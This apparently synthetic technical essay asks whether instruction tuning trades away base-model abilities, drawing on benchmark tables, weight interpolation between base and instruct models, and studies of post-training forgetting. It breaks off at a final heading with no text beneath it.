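# Base and instruction-tuned language models: is it a zero-sum trade-off, and what lies between them?

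## The two models and the line between them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train the model in two phases. Pretraining, on trillions of tokens of text, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, the only kind most people have used, which answers questions and carries out requests.

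Models often lose some of their earlier abilities in post-training. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax when it comes from training a model to follow human preferences. It is unclear how large the loss is, how much of it is real, and whether developers can avoid it. One way to find out is to mix the weights of the two models and test the result. The models normally have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and anyone with both sets of weights can mix them in any proportion.

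### What pretraining produces

At each position in a training text, the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. This objective has no terms specific to questions, answers or users.

RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but it did not stop after the answer and went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

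People therefore use a base model by writing a document whose natural continuation is what they want. For a translation, they write several English sentences, each followed by its French version, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue. This is called few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which tested OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, set out the standard terms. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. A one-shot prompt contains a description of the task and one example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only the description. The model's weights stay fixed in all three cases. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, so changing only the prompt added about seven points. The paper also notes that an instruction without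 examples can leave the expected format unclear, even to a person. A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the knowledge.

A model called "base" may now have already trained on instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully, and then a shorter stage to extend the length of text the models can handle. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. During this stage, the 7B model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Much of the new data was mathematics, so the gain can't all be attributed to instructions. Still, comparing this base model with its instruct version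 will understate the effect of instruction data, because the base model has already trained on a good deal of instruct-style text.

### What post-training adds

Post-training takes much less time than the earlier stages. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues put pretraining, midtraining and length extension at about 47 days and post-training at about 9. Their post-training recipe for Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before answering, has three stages that many other developers also use in some form.

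Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on requests paired with good responses. The 32B model trained on about 2.25 million of these pairs, most written by other AI models. The model learns what an answer looks like and where it ends.

Preference tuning works on pairs of responses to the same request, one better than the other. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The contrast between the two responses is what counts. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, made their model worse. The same kind of text became useful when they paired the strong model's responses with those of a much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters.

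In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a final number or running code against tests. Training then makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely, so the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating text it is given. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal, and the Olmo 3 recipe discards it. General chat has no such checker, so a language model judges the answers instead.

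The scores of Olmo 3 Think 32B after each stage show how differently the stages act:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
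| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, rated by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Post-training consists of several steps, which don't all move scores in the same direction. Math scores rose at every step, but preference tuning raised the chat score by 9.5 points and lowered the IFEval score by 3.3, and reinforcement learning then did roughly the reverse.

### The chat template

An instruct model takes its input in a fixed layout called the chat template. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it after the user's text, and a third opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. The instruct model is therefore still completing a document, and post-training has made it very good at completing this kind. Some base models also come with a template. *DUET* (2026) used the ones that ship with the 1.7B and 4B base versions of Qwen3.

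The template is a nuisance for anyone comparing the two models, because the usual practice changes two things at once, the weights and the prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the problem. The experiment asked models to produce random draws from a specified probability distribution and measured how far the draws fell from the target, with 0 a perfect match. The Qwen2.5 base model, prompted with three worked examples, averaged 0.198. The instruct model, prompted through its template, averaged 0.540, which looks like a severe loss. Given the same three-example prompt as the base model, the instruct model averaged 0.317. About two-thirds of the apparent damage went away with no change to the weights. (The figures come from separate runs, so the fraction is rough.)

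The cleanest design runs both models with and without the chat template. *As a Language Model* (2026) did this in a study of how models refer to themselves. Often this isn't possible. *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) skipped the chat benchmark for base models that had no template. A model halfway between base and instruct has no obviously correct prompt, and its results can depend on which prompt the experimenter picked.

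### Mixing the weights

Write θ_base and θ_instruct for the two lists of weights. The weight difference is

Δ = θ_instruct − θ_base,

taken one parameter at a time. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this object a task vector and showed that adding a scaled copy of it to a model is a workable way to edit the model's behaviour. An interpolated model sits at position λ on the straight line between the endpoints:

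θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_instruct = θ_base + λΔ.

At λ = 0 this is the base model and at λ = 1 the instruct model. Take a network with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (λ = 0) | 0.80 | −0.30 | 1.20 |
| Instruct (λ = 1) | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Difference Δ | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.25 | 0.825 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.10 |

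Post-training did not change the second weight, so it is the same everywhere on the line. The procedure needs no data or training, only two models whose weights match up. Small mismatches are simple to fix. For example, the instruct version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B has some special tokens that the base version lacks, so İrsoy and colleagues kept the instruct model's weights for those tokens at every λ.

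Averaging two models' weights does not generally average their outputs. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), which applied the same formula to image classifiers, notes that it does exactly that when fine-tuning has changed only a final linear layer. In a deeper network, weights multiply one another. Suppose the toy network's output is weight 1 times weight 3. The base model outputs 0.96 and the instruct model 0.90, which average to 0.93, but the model at λ = 0.5 outputs 0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935. The gap is tiny here, but a real network compounds an enormous number of such products. No rule guarantees that the result is harmless, or even that the loss stays low between the two models (a large rise would be a loss barrier), so the interpolated model has to be run and tested.

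Many experiments use spherical interpolation. *SimMerge* (2026) defines it as rescaling each layer's two weight vectors to length one, moving along the arc between them instead of the straight line, and then restoring their average length. When the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the arc is almost straight, and the version in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) uses the linear formula instead.

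### Interpolated models and saved checkpoints

A training run also produces in-between models, and developers can save the weights at any step. These checkpoints differ from interpolated models, which lie on the straight line between the base and tuned models. Training takes many small steps, each depending on the current data, so its path need not be straight.

The weight difference between the base and instruct models is the sum of the changes from fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A model at λ = 0.5 therefore has half of each change, while the checkpoint saved at the end of fine-tuning has all of the first and none of the other two. Both are partway between base and instruct, but the training run may never have come near the λ = 0.5 model.

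Researchers often study interpolated models because checkpoints from partway through post-training are rarely available, especially for the best open models. İrsoy and colleagues give this reason for using interpolated models as a surrogate. A few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, though. Ettinger and colleagues released them along with the final models, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD hardware, with checkpoints from every major stage.

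Either endpoint may be a mixture of models. The final Olmo 3 32B base model is an average of three checkpoints from the end of its last training stage, at steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921, and the fine-tuned Think model is a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates. These averages combine closely related models rather than a base model and its instruct version, but they mean that the weights at λ = 0 are not always ones that an optimizer reached.

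### Trade-off, zero-sum and dominance

People who say that instruction tuning "trades away" ability can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets used for another. Invented scores on two tests are enough to pull them apart:

| Model | Trivia | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 20 |
| Interpolated, λ = 0.7 | 69 | 80 |
| Instruct | 64 | 80 |

There is a trade-off if post-training lowers some ability while raising others. Here there is one, since trivia falls from 70 to 64.

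The much stronger zero-sum claim is that every gain comes with an equal loss. It fails on these numbers, because the instruct model gains 60 points and loses 6. A defender could object that points on different tests aren't directly comparable, and that one trivia point might be worth ten of the others. At that rate the instruct model does break even, but the interpolated model loses one trivia point, worth 10, and gains 60, so no single exchange rate balances both. The zero-sum claim seems worth testing only if the same rate must hold for every model, because with just two models and one loss, some rate will always make the gain and the loss equal.

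One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one. The interpolated model ties the instruct model on instructions and beats it by 5 on trivia, so the claim that no available model dominates the instruct model is false here. Anyone who cared only about these two tests would have no reason to use the instruct model.

There is still a trade-off. No model in the table scores 70 on trivia and 80 on instruction-following, and a user who wants the last trivia point must give up 60 points of instruction-following. A trade-off that isn't zero-sum doesn't imply dominance either. If the interpolated model had scored 67 and 60, its gains and losses would still not balance at the ten-to-one rate, but no model would dominate the instruct model, which would still be clearly better at following instructions. Dominance is harder to show, and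 a model that dominates the instruct model refutes zero-sum at any positive exchange rate.

Judging whether one model is "at least as good" as another also requires accounting for noise in their scores. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found a typical standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about 0.2 on MMLU, a much larger exam-style test. A one-point lead is therefore within the noise on GPQA but well outside it on MMLU.

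The choice of measures matters more than any of this. If we add a third invented test, refusing harmful requests, on which the interpolated model scores 55 and the instruct model scores 85, the interpolated model no longer dominates, even though the models are the same. Exact ties aside, adding tests can remove dominance but never create it, so dominance is easier to find with fewer tests. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) write in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that the trade is not zero-sum, based on accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). A reader who also counts safety may reach a different conclusion about the same models.

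## What instruction tuning does to pretrained knowledge

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and found that the resulting models, called InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this drop an alignment tax.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Contractors then ranked model outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning method called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model.

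Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The cost appeared on tests of reading and translation. To reduce it, the researchers mixed ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data into the PPO step. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO mixed with pretraining data |
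|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO alone lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining data recovered all the points lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of those lost on DROP and translation. It also raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

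Without worked examples in the prompt, the mixed model recovered much less of the loss. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the mixed model 15.2. Even in the original demonstration of the alignment tax, whether fine-tuning lowered the DROP score depended on the prompt. The fine-tuned model matched GPT-3 when the prompt contained examples and fell 12 points behind when it didn't.

They also tried a simpler remedy, which was to increase the penalty on outputs that GPT-3 would have assigned low probability. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the lost scores, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which probably explains why it helped so little with other kinds of text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) later found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that replaying pretraining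 data nearly eliminates forgetting, except in models with little spare capacity, where new learning has to displace old knowledge.

### Counting answers lost and gained

A test average is a poor measure of forgetting. If a model loses ten answers and gains ten others, its score stays the same, though someone who needed one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, which gives four possible outcomes:

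| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retention | Forgetting |
| **Wrong before** | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Forgetting (F) and backward transfer (BT) are shares of all N questions:

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The change in accuracy equals BT − F, so an average reveals only the difference between the two.

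Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Two models that answered yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% forgetting without either of them knowing anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the k options. A guess is then wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right. With accuracy a, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). Multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate afterwards gives the forgetting expected from chance:

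F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from F and set any negative result to zero. The chance term for backward transfer is the same number, so the correction normally doesn't change the difference between gains and losses.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Lucky guesses made up 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the original answers, and 6.7% × 0.3 is 2%, which leaves 8% after the correction. (Harmon and colleagues write "about 6%" for this example, but their formula gives 8%.)

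Even the corrected figures, including the 8%, may be too high, because the formula assumes that lucky guesses go wrong after training at the same 30% rate as all other answers. If the model had to guess at a question before training, it probably still has to guess afterwards, and a guess among four options fails 75% of the time. If every lucky guess failed at that rate, chance would account for 5 points of forgetting instead of 2.

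They also contain sampling noise, because the models generated their answers with some randomness and can answer differently on two runs. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model made by further reinforcement learning on a model that could already reason at length, gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the further training barely changed the original model, yet the results show 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, and results for weaker models may be noisier.

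### What Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to twelve public benchmarks, grouped by subject. The table gives their results for instruction tuning in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Each cell shows corrected forgetting first and backward transfer second, as percentages of questions.

| Group | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
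| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 11.2 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
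| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
| Total | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

Instruction tuning changed the outcome on about 22% of questions for Llama, but the average hides this because gains exceeded losses by only 0.6 points. Llama's results might look zero-sum on their own, but the Qwen2.5 models gained more than they lost at every size, and the 7B model gained about a third more than it lost.

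After instruction tuning, every model had a net gain of 11 to 15 points in mathematics and a net loss in culture, which was 21 points in Llama. Every model also had a net loss in knowledge, except the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which gained.

It is doubtful that instruction tuning simply makes models better at reasoning and worse at facts, because the task groups don't separate the two cleanly. Culture consists of two tasks, one on whether sentences about sports are plausible and one on recommending films. Knowledge includes two sets of general-knowledge questions from MMLU, but also tests of counting objects and understanding short stories. Most of the factual subjects are in other groups. Liberal arts covers world religions, prehistory and international law, and Science and technology covers anatomy, astronomy and virology. The 32B model lost 5.3% of the questions in Liberal arts and gained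 4.6%, while in Science and technology it lost 4.4% and gained 9.5%. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests partly because they showed similar trends in forgetting, so sharp contrasts between groups are partly a result of the grouping.

They conclude that larger models forget less. Total forgetting does fall, from 8.5% at 3B to 6.7% at 32B, and logic, common sense, liberal arts and science follow the same pattern. But in the knowledge category, forgetting rises with model size from 6.8% to 15.0% and then 23.4%, before dropping to 15.3% at 32B. Forgetting in the culture category is also higher at every larger size than at 3B.

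The exception remains even after accounting for larger models having more right answers to lose. As a share of the Knowledge questions each base model could answer without guessing (estimated with the same correction), the losses were about 14%, 26%, 30% and 22%. In logic, the equivalent share fell from 30% at 3B to 6% at 32B. The Qwen2.5-Coder models, which had extra pretraining on code before their own instruction tuning, show the same pattern, with total forgetting falling from 13.0% at 3B to 8.4% at 32B while forgetting in Knowledge rises from 12.6% to 17.6%. The claim about size seems to hold for most abilities, but not for the two groups that lose most.

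### What the prompt and the scoring contribute

Here too, the prompts differed as well as the weights. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples to show them the answer format, while instruct models received only an instruction, inside their chat template where they had one. This is a reasonable way to get good performance from each, but on MMLU the base models' examples contained no written reasoning, while the instruct models were told to think step by step. Some of the gain in mathematics and science must come from this difference, though the scores can't be used to tell how much.

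Then a program has to find the answer in the text. Models were instructed to finish with a line such as "Answer: B", and a model that gave the right option in another form might get no credit. Models trained heavily on code were especially prone to this. Some put the answer inside Python code, and others wrote the number instead of its letter when the options were numbers.

The choice of prompt can greatly affect how much a model appears to have forgotten. When Harmon and colleagues tested the code-trained Qwen2.5 models with the prompts they used for instruct models, forgetting looked severe, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. They warn that their measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer often reflects knowledge becoming easier to elicit.

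### Recall without answer options

Multiple choice also puts the right answer in front of the model. Asking for a fact without options is a harder test of memory, and instruct models have done consistently worse on it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every instruct model scored lower than its base:

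| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Instruct accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0 | 43.4 |

Their scoring searched the output for any accepted name of the answer, so length alone should not have made a reply count as wrong. But the prompts differed again, with worked examples for the base models and the chat template for the instruct models. Huang and colleagues reran three of the instruct models with the base models' prompts, but counted confident errors (wrong answers given at least 95% probability) instead of measuring accuracy. By their counts, dropping the chat format removed 85% of the rise in such errors after instruction tuning in a Llama 8B model, 66% in Qwen3 8B and 49% in Mistral 7B, yet they attribute most of the rise to the weights.

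A better-controlled comparison comes from a competition entry. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, needed a model that could fill gaps in a database from memory, and tested candidates by asking for the areas of 100 places. An answer within 5% of the true figure counted as right. They asked each question in several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers, and took the most common one. They also gave the instruct models exactly the same unfinished sentences as the base models:

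| Model | Base | Instruct, chat prompt | Instruct, same prompt as base | Right answer in at least one sample: base | Right answer in at least one sample: instruct, chat prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

Here the prompt explains almost none of the loss. Both instruct versions of Google's Gemma 3 did slightly worse with the base model's prompt. The loss also varies widely between models. Instruction tuning lowered the score of Gemma 2 27B by 8 points and that of Gemma 3 27B by 29, though the two models are nearly the same size and come from the same developer. The 8-point drop could be luck, since the test had only 100 questions. When Khalil and Mourad ran their full system, with matched prompts, on all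 six kinds of fact in the competition, the instruct version of Gemma 2 27B lost nothing, Mistral Nemo lost 1.6 points, and both Gemma 3 models lost 8.5.

Instruction tuning does not necessarily destroy factual recall, since Gemma 2 did not suffer the same loss. Something in the particular tuning run must matter, and a large loss of this kind looks avoidable.

Khalil and Mourad go further and say that Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned. In about a quarter of cases, the right answer stopped appearing even in repeated samples. But an answer with a low probability can still have left a trace in the weights. Instruct models also tend to repeat their answers. Huang and colleagues found that 68% of the confident errors in their instruct models came back as the same false name when they sampled again. When samples vary less, a low-probability right answer is less likely to appear, so its absence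 from a dozen samples isn't good evidence that the model has lost the fact.

### Erased or unexpressed

Someone who stops speaking a childhood language may be unable to produce a word, yet recognise it at once and relearn it faster than a beginner would. Knowledge that a language model seems to lose during instruction tuning can be tested in similar ways. If the knowledge survives, the model may produce it when prompted differently, pick the right answer from a list, or, after a little retraining, recover far more than the retraining data contained.

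In *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) gave an early account of why the prompt might matter. A language model has to infer its task from the input. Fine-tuning shifts that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Knowing but Not Saying*. The old ability remains, but the model applies it less often because it misidentifies the task. A prompt that makes the intended task clearer should then restore the ability, and Kotha and colleagues found cases where changing the prompt did.

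To see what the failures consist of, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on medical multiple-choice questions, with target answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. Afterwards, the model's score on TriviaQA, which requires an exact match with the reference answer, fell from 65.0 to 44.0. Its score on MMLU subjects outside medicine, where it only had to choose an option, rose slightly from 64.8 to 65.5.

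Those tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested the same facts by both recall and multiple choice. Exact-match recall fell from 63.1 to 43.8, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. They then read 300 of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers to questions the base model had got right. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Exact match can be very misleading. After the same training, a small Qwen2.5 model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.6 to 1.0, though it can hardly have forgotten nearly every trivia answer it knew. It scored 13.6 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

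This is strong evidence that recall can fall mostly because a model fails to express knowledge it still has, but it is weaker evidence about instruct models generally. Chen and colleagues trained on one narrow kind of question, whose answers look nothing like the short names TriviaQA expects, so a clash of formats was likely. Recognition is also easier than recall, so a model's memory of a fact could weaken a good deal and still be strong enough for it to pick the right option out of four. And in Gemma 3, giving the instruct model the base model's prompt did not help.

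Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that brief training on a few old examples could undo apparent forgetting, which they called spurious forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and reports a stranger case, in which old facts came back without the model seeing any of them again.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two sets of invented biographies until it could recall all the facts in both. Then they fine-tuned it on new people only, choosing biographies that overlapped with just one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly for the rest of training. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, recall declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery.

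To explain this, they built a much smaller network that stores each fact as a link between a key (the person) and an answer. The key for fact i is

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i,

where μ is a component common to all keys, e_i is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, from which the network reads off an answer. Now suppose that all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts all push towards that half. Because every key contains μ, the same push reaches the hidden states of the old facts, which move together at a rate of roughly α times the average error. Old facts with answers in the other half then lose out to the new answers.

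The old facts kept their positions relative to one another throughout the collapse. Even when recall was lowest, the model still ranked the correct answer for most of these facts first among the answers in their half. When Palit and colleagues removed only the part of the weight change that acted on μ, recall returned almost completely.

The unaided recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales hidden states to a standard size. Without it, the collapse was permanent. Because the size is fixed, a growing common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies each fact. This does not affect the new facts while they are still unlearned. Once the network has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training removes it and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, causing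 the slow decline at the end.

So hidden and eroded knowledge can coexist in the same model, and a single test score can't separate them. That finding comes from training on new facts, which is not the purpose of instruction tuning, although instruction data inevitably contains some facts that the base model didn't know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) addresses that case and treats the false answers that follow such training as forgetting. It trains a model on a mixture of facts the model knows well and facts it doesn't know, then tests it on other well-known facts kept out of the training data. The known facts in the mixture give the model practice with the question format, so a drop in accuracy on the held-out facts is harder to blame on unfamiliarity with the task.

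*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares where the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B draw on stored knowledge when they judge whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" are true. The important layers and words were nearly identical in both versions, which is evidence against a wholesale reorganisation of stored knowledge. But true-or-false judgements again test recognition, and two models could store facts in the same place and still differ in how reliably they can produce them.

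Instruction tuning isn't the only reason a model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that recall, rather than storage, is the main limit on factual accuracy in leading models. Failures were concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse the direction in which the model learned the fact. Letting the model think before answering helped. An instruct model that gives quick, short answers could therefore appear to have lost more knowledge than it has.

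Palit and colleagues also tested their remedy on a pretrained language model. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts without losing accuracy on the new ones. This is relevant to interpolated models because setting λ below 1 also removes part of the weight change. Interpolation is much less selective, since it also weakens the parts that taught the model to follow instructions. But where tuning hid knowledge instead of erasing it, moving even partway back towards the base model might recover some of it.

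## The weight difference and linear mode connectivity

Whether an interpolated model works at all depends on the weight difference Δ and on how the loss changes along the line between the two models.

### How far post-training moves the weights

Post-training usually moves the weights very little. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruct versions, one weight matrix at a time, using the ratio

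ε = ‖W_instruct − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the three-weight network that illustrated interpolation earlier, the top is √(0.10² + 0.20²), or 0.22, and the bottom is 1.47, so ε is about 15%. Wang averaged the ratio over the matrices in each transformer block (the repeated unit that makes up most of a language model) and then over the blocks:

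| Pair | Size of the weight difference, as a share of the base weights |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.6% |

The weights also stay in nearly the same proportions to one another. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in exact proportion and close to 0 for unrelated lists, was at least 0.99 in all eight pairs.

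It is unclear why some developers move the weights 20 times as far as others. Wang suggests that Llama 3.2 had heavier reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in architecture and data. The distance can change a lot between versions from the same developer. It was 61% for the first Gemma 2B and 14% for Mistral 7B v0.1. Llama changed less between versions, with Llama 2 7B at 5.2%, close to Llama 3.1 8B.

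The size of the weight difference is also a poor predictor of how much the answers change. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed the outcome on about 19% of questions in Qwen2.5 7B and about 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama's weights moved three times as far. Across the eight pairs, larger weight differences tended to come with larger gains on MMLU (a correlation of 0.82). But eight pairs is a very small sample, and Wang used only 30 questions per subject.

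### How much of the difference is needed

In 2024, Yu and colleagues showed that 90% of the entries in the weight difference Δ, and sometimes 99%, can often be removed from models trained with supervised fine-tuning with little loss of performance, provided that the remaining entries are scaled up. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets a random fraction p of the entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the remaining entries are multiplied by ten.

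DARE is very different from moving to λ = 0.1, which also removes 90% of Δ in a sense. Each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights. After dropping and rescaling, post-training contributes about as much to that sum as before, with some random error. At λ = 0.1, it contributes a tenth as much. DARE's results therefore show that the individual entries are redundant, but give little evidence about whether a model can do without part of their total effect.

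Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. Rounding probably explains some of the unchanged weights. Developers usually save weights in a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a change of less than half a step is lost. Mistral's entire weight difference is 0.6%, or about one rounding step on a typical weight.

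Wang's results don't contradict this. Only 2 of the 339 tensors (arrays of weights) in Qwen2.5 7B, and none of the 291 in Llama 3.1 8B, were identical before and after post-training. Wang concludes that post-training shifts every parameter, but that doesn't follow, because a tensor can hold millions of weights and counts as changed if even one of them has moved.

A small difference can still be hard to compress. Wang tried to compress Δ by writing the change in each matrix as the product of two thin matrices, accurate to within 5%. In 87 of the 88 blocks tested, from three sizes of Qwen2.5, the thin matrices took up more space than the original block. Much of Δ may still be unnecessary for the model's behaviour, since this test measured only how closely the thin matrices reproduced its values.

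### Adding the difference to another model

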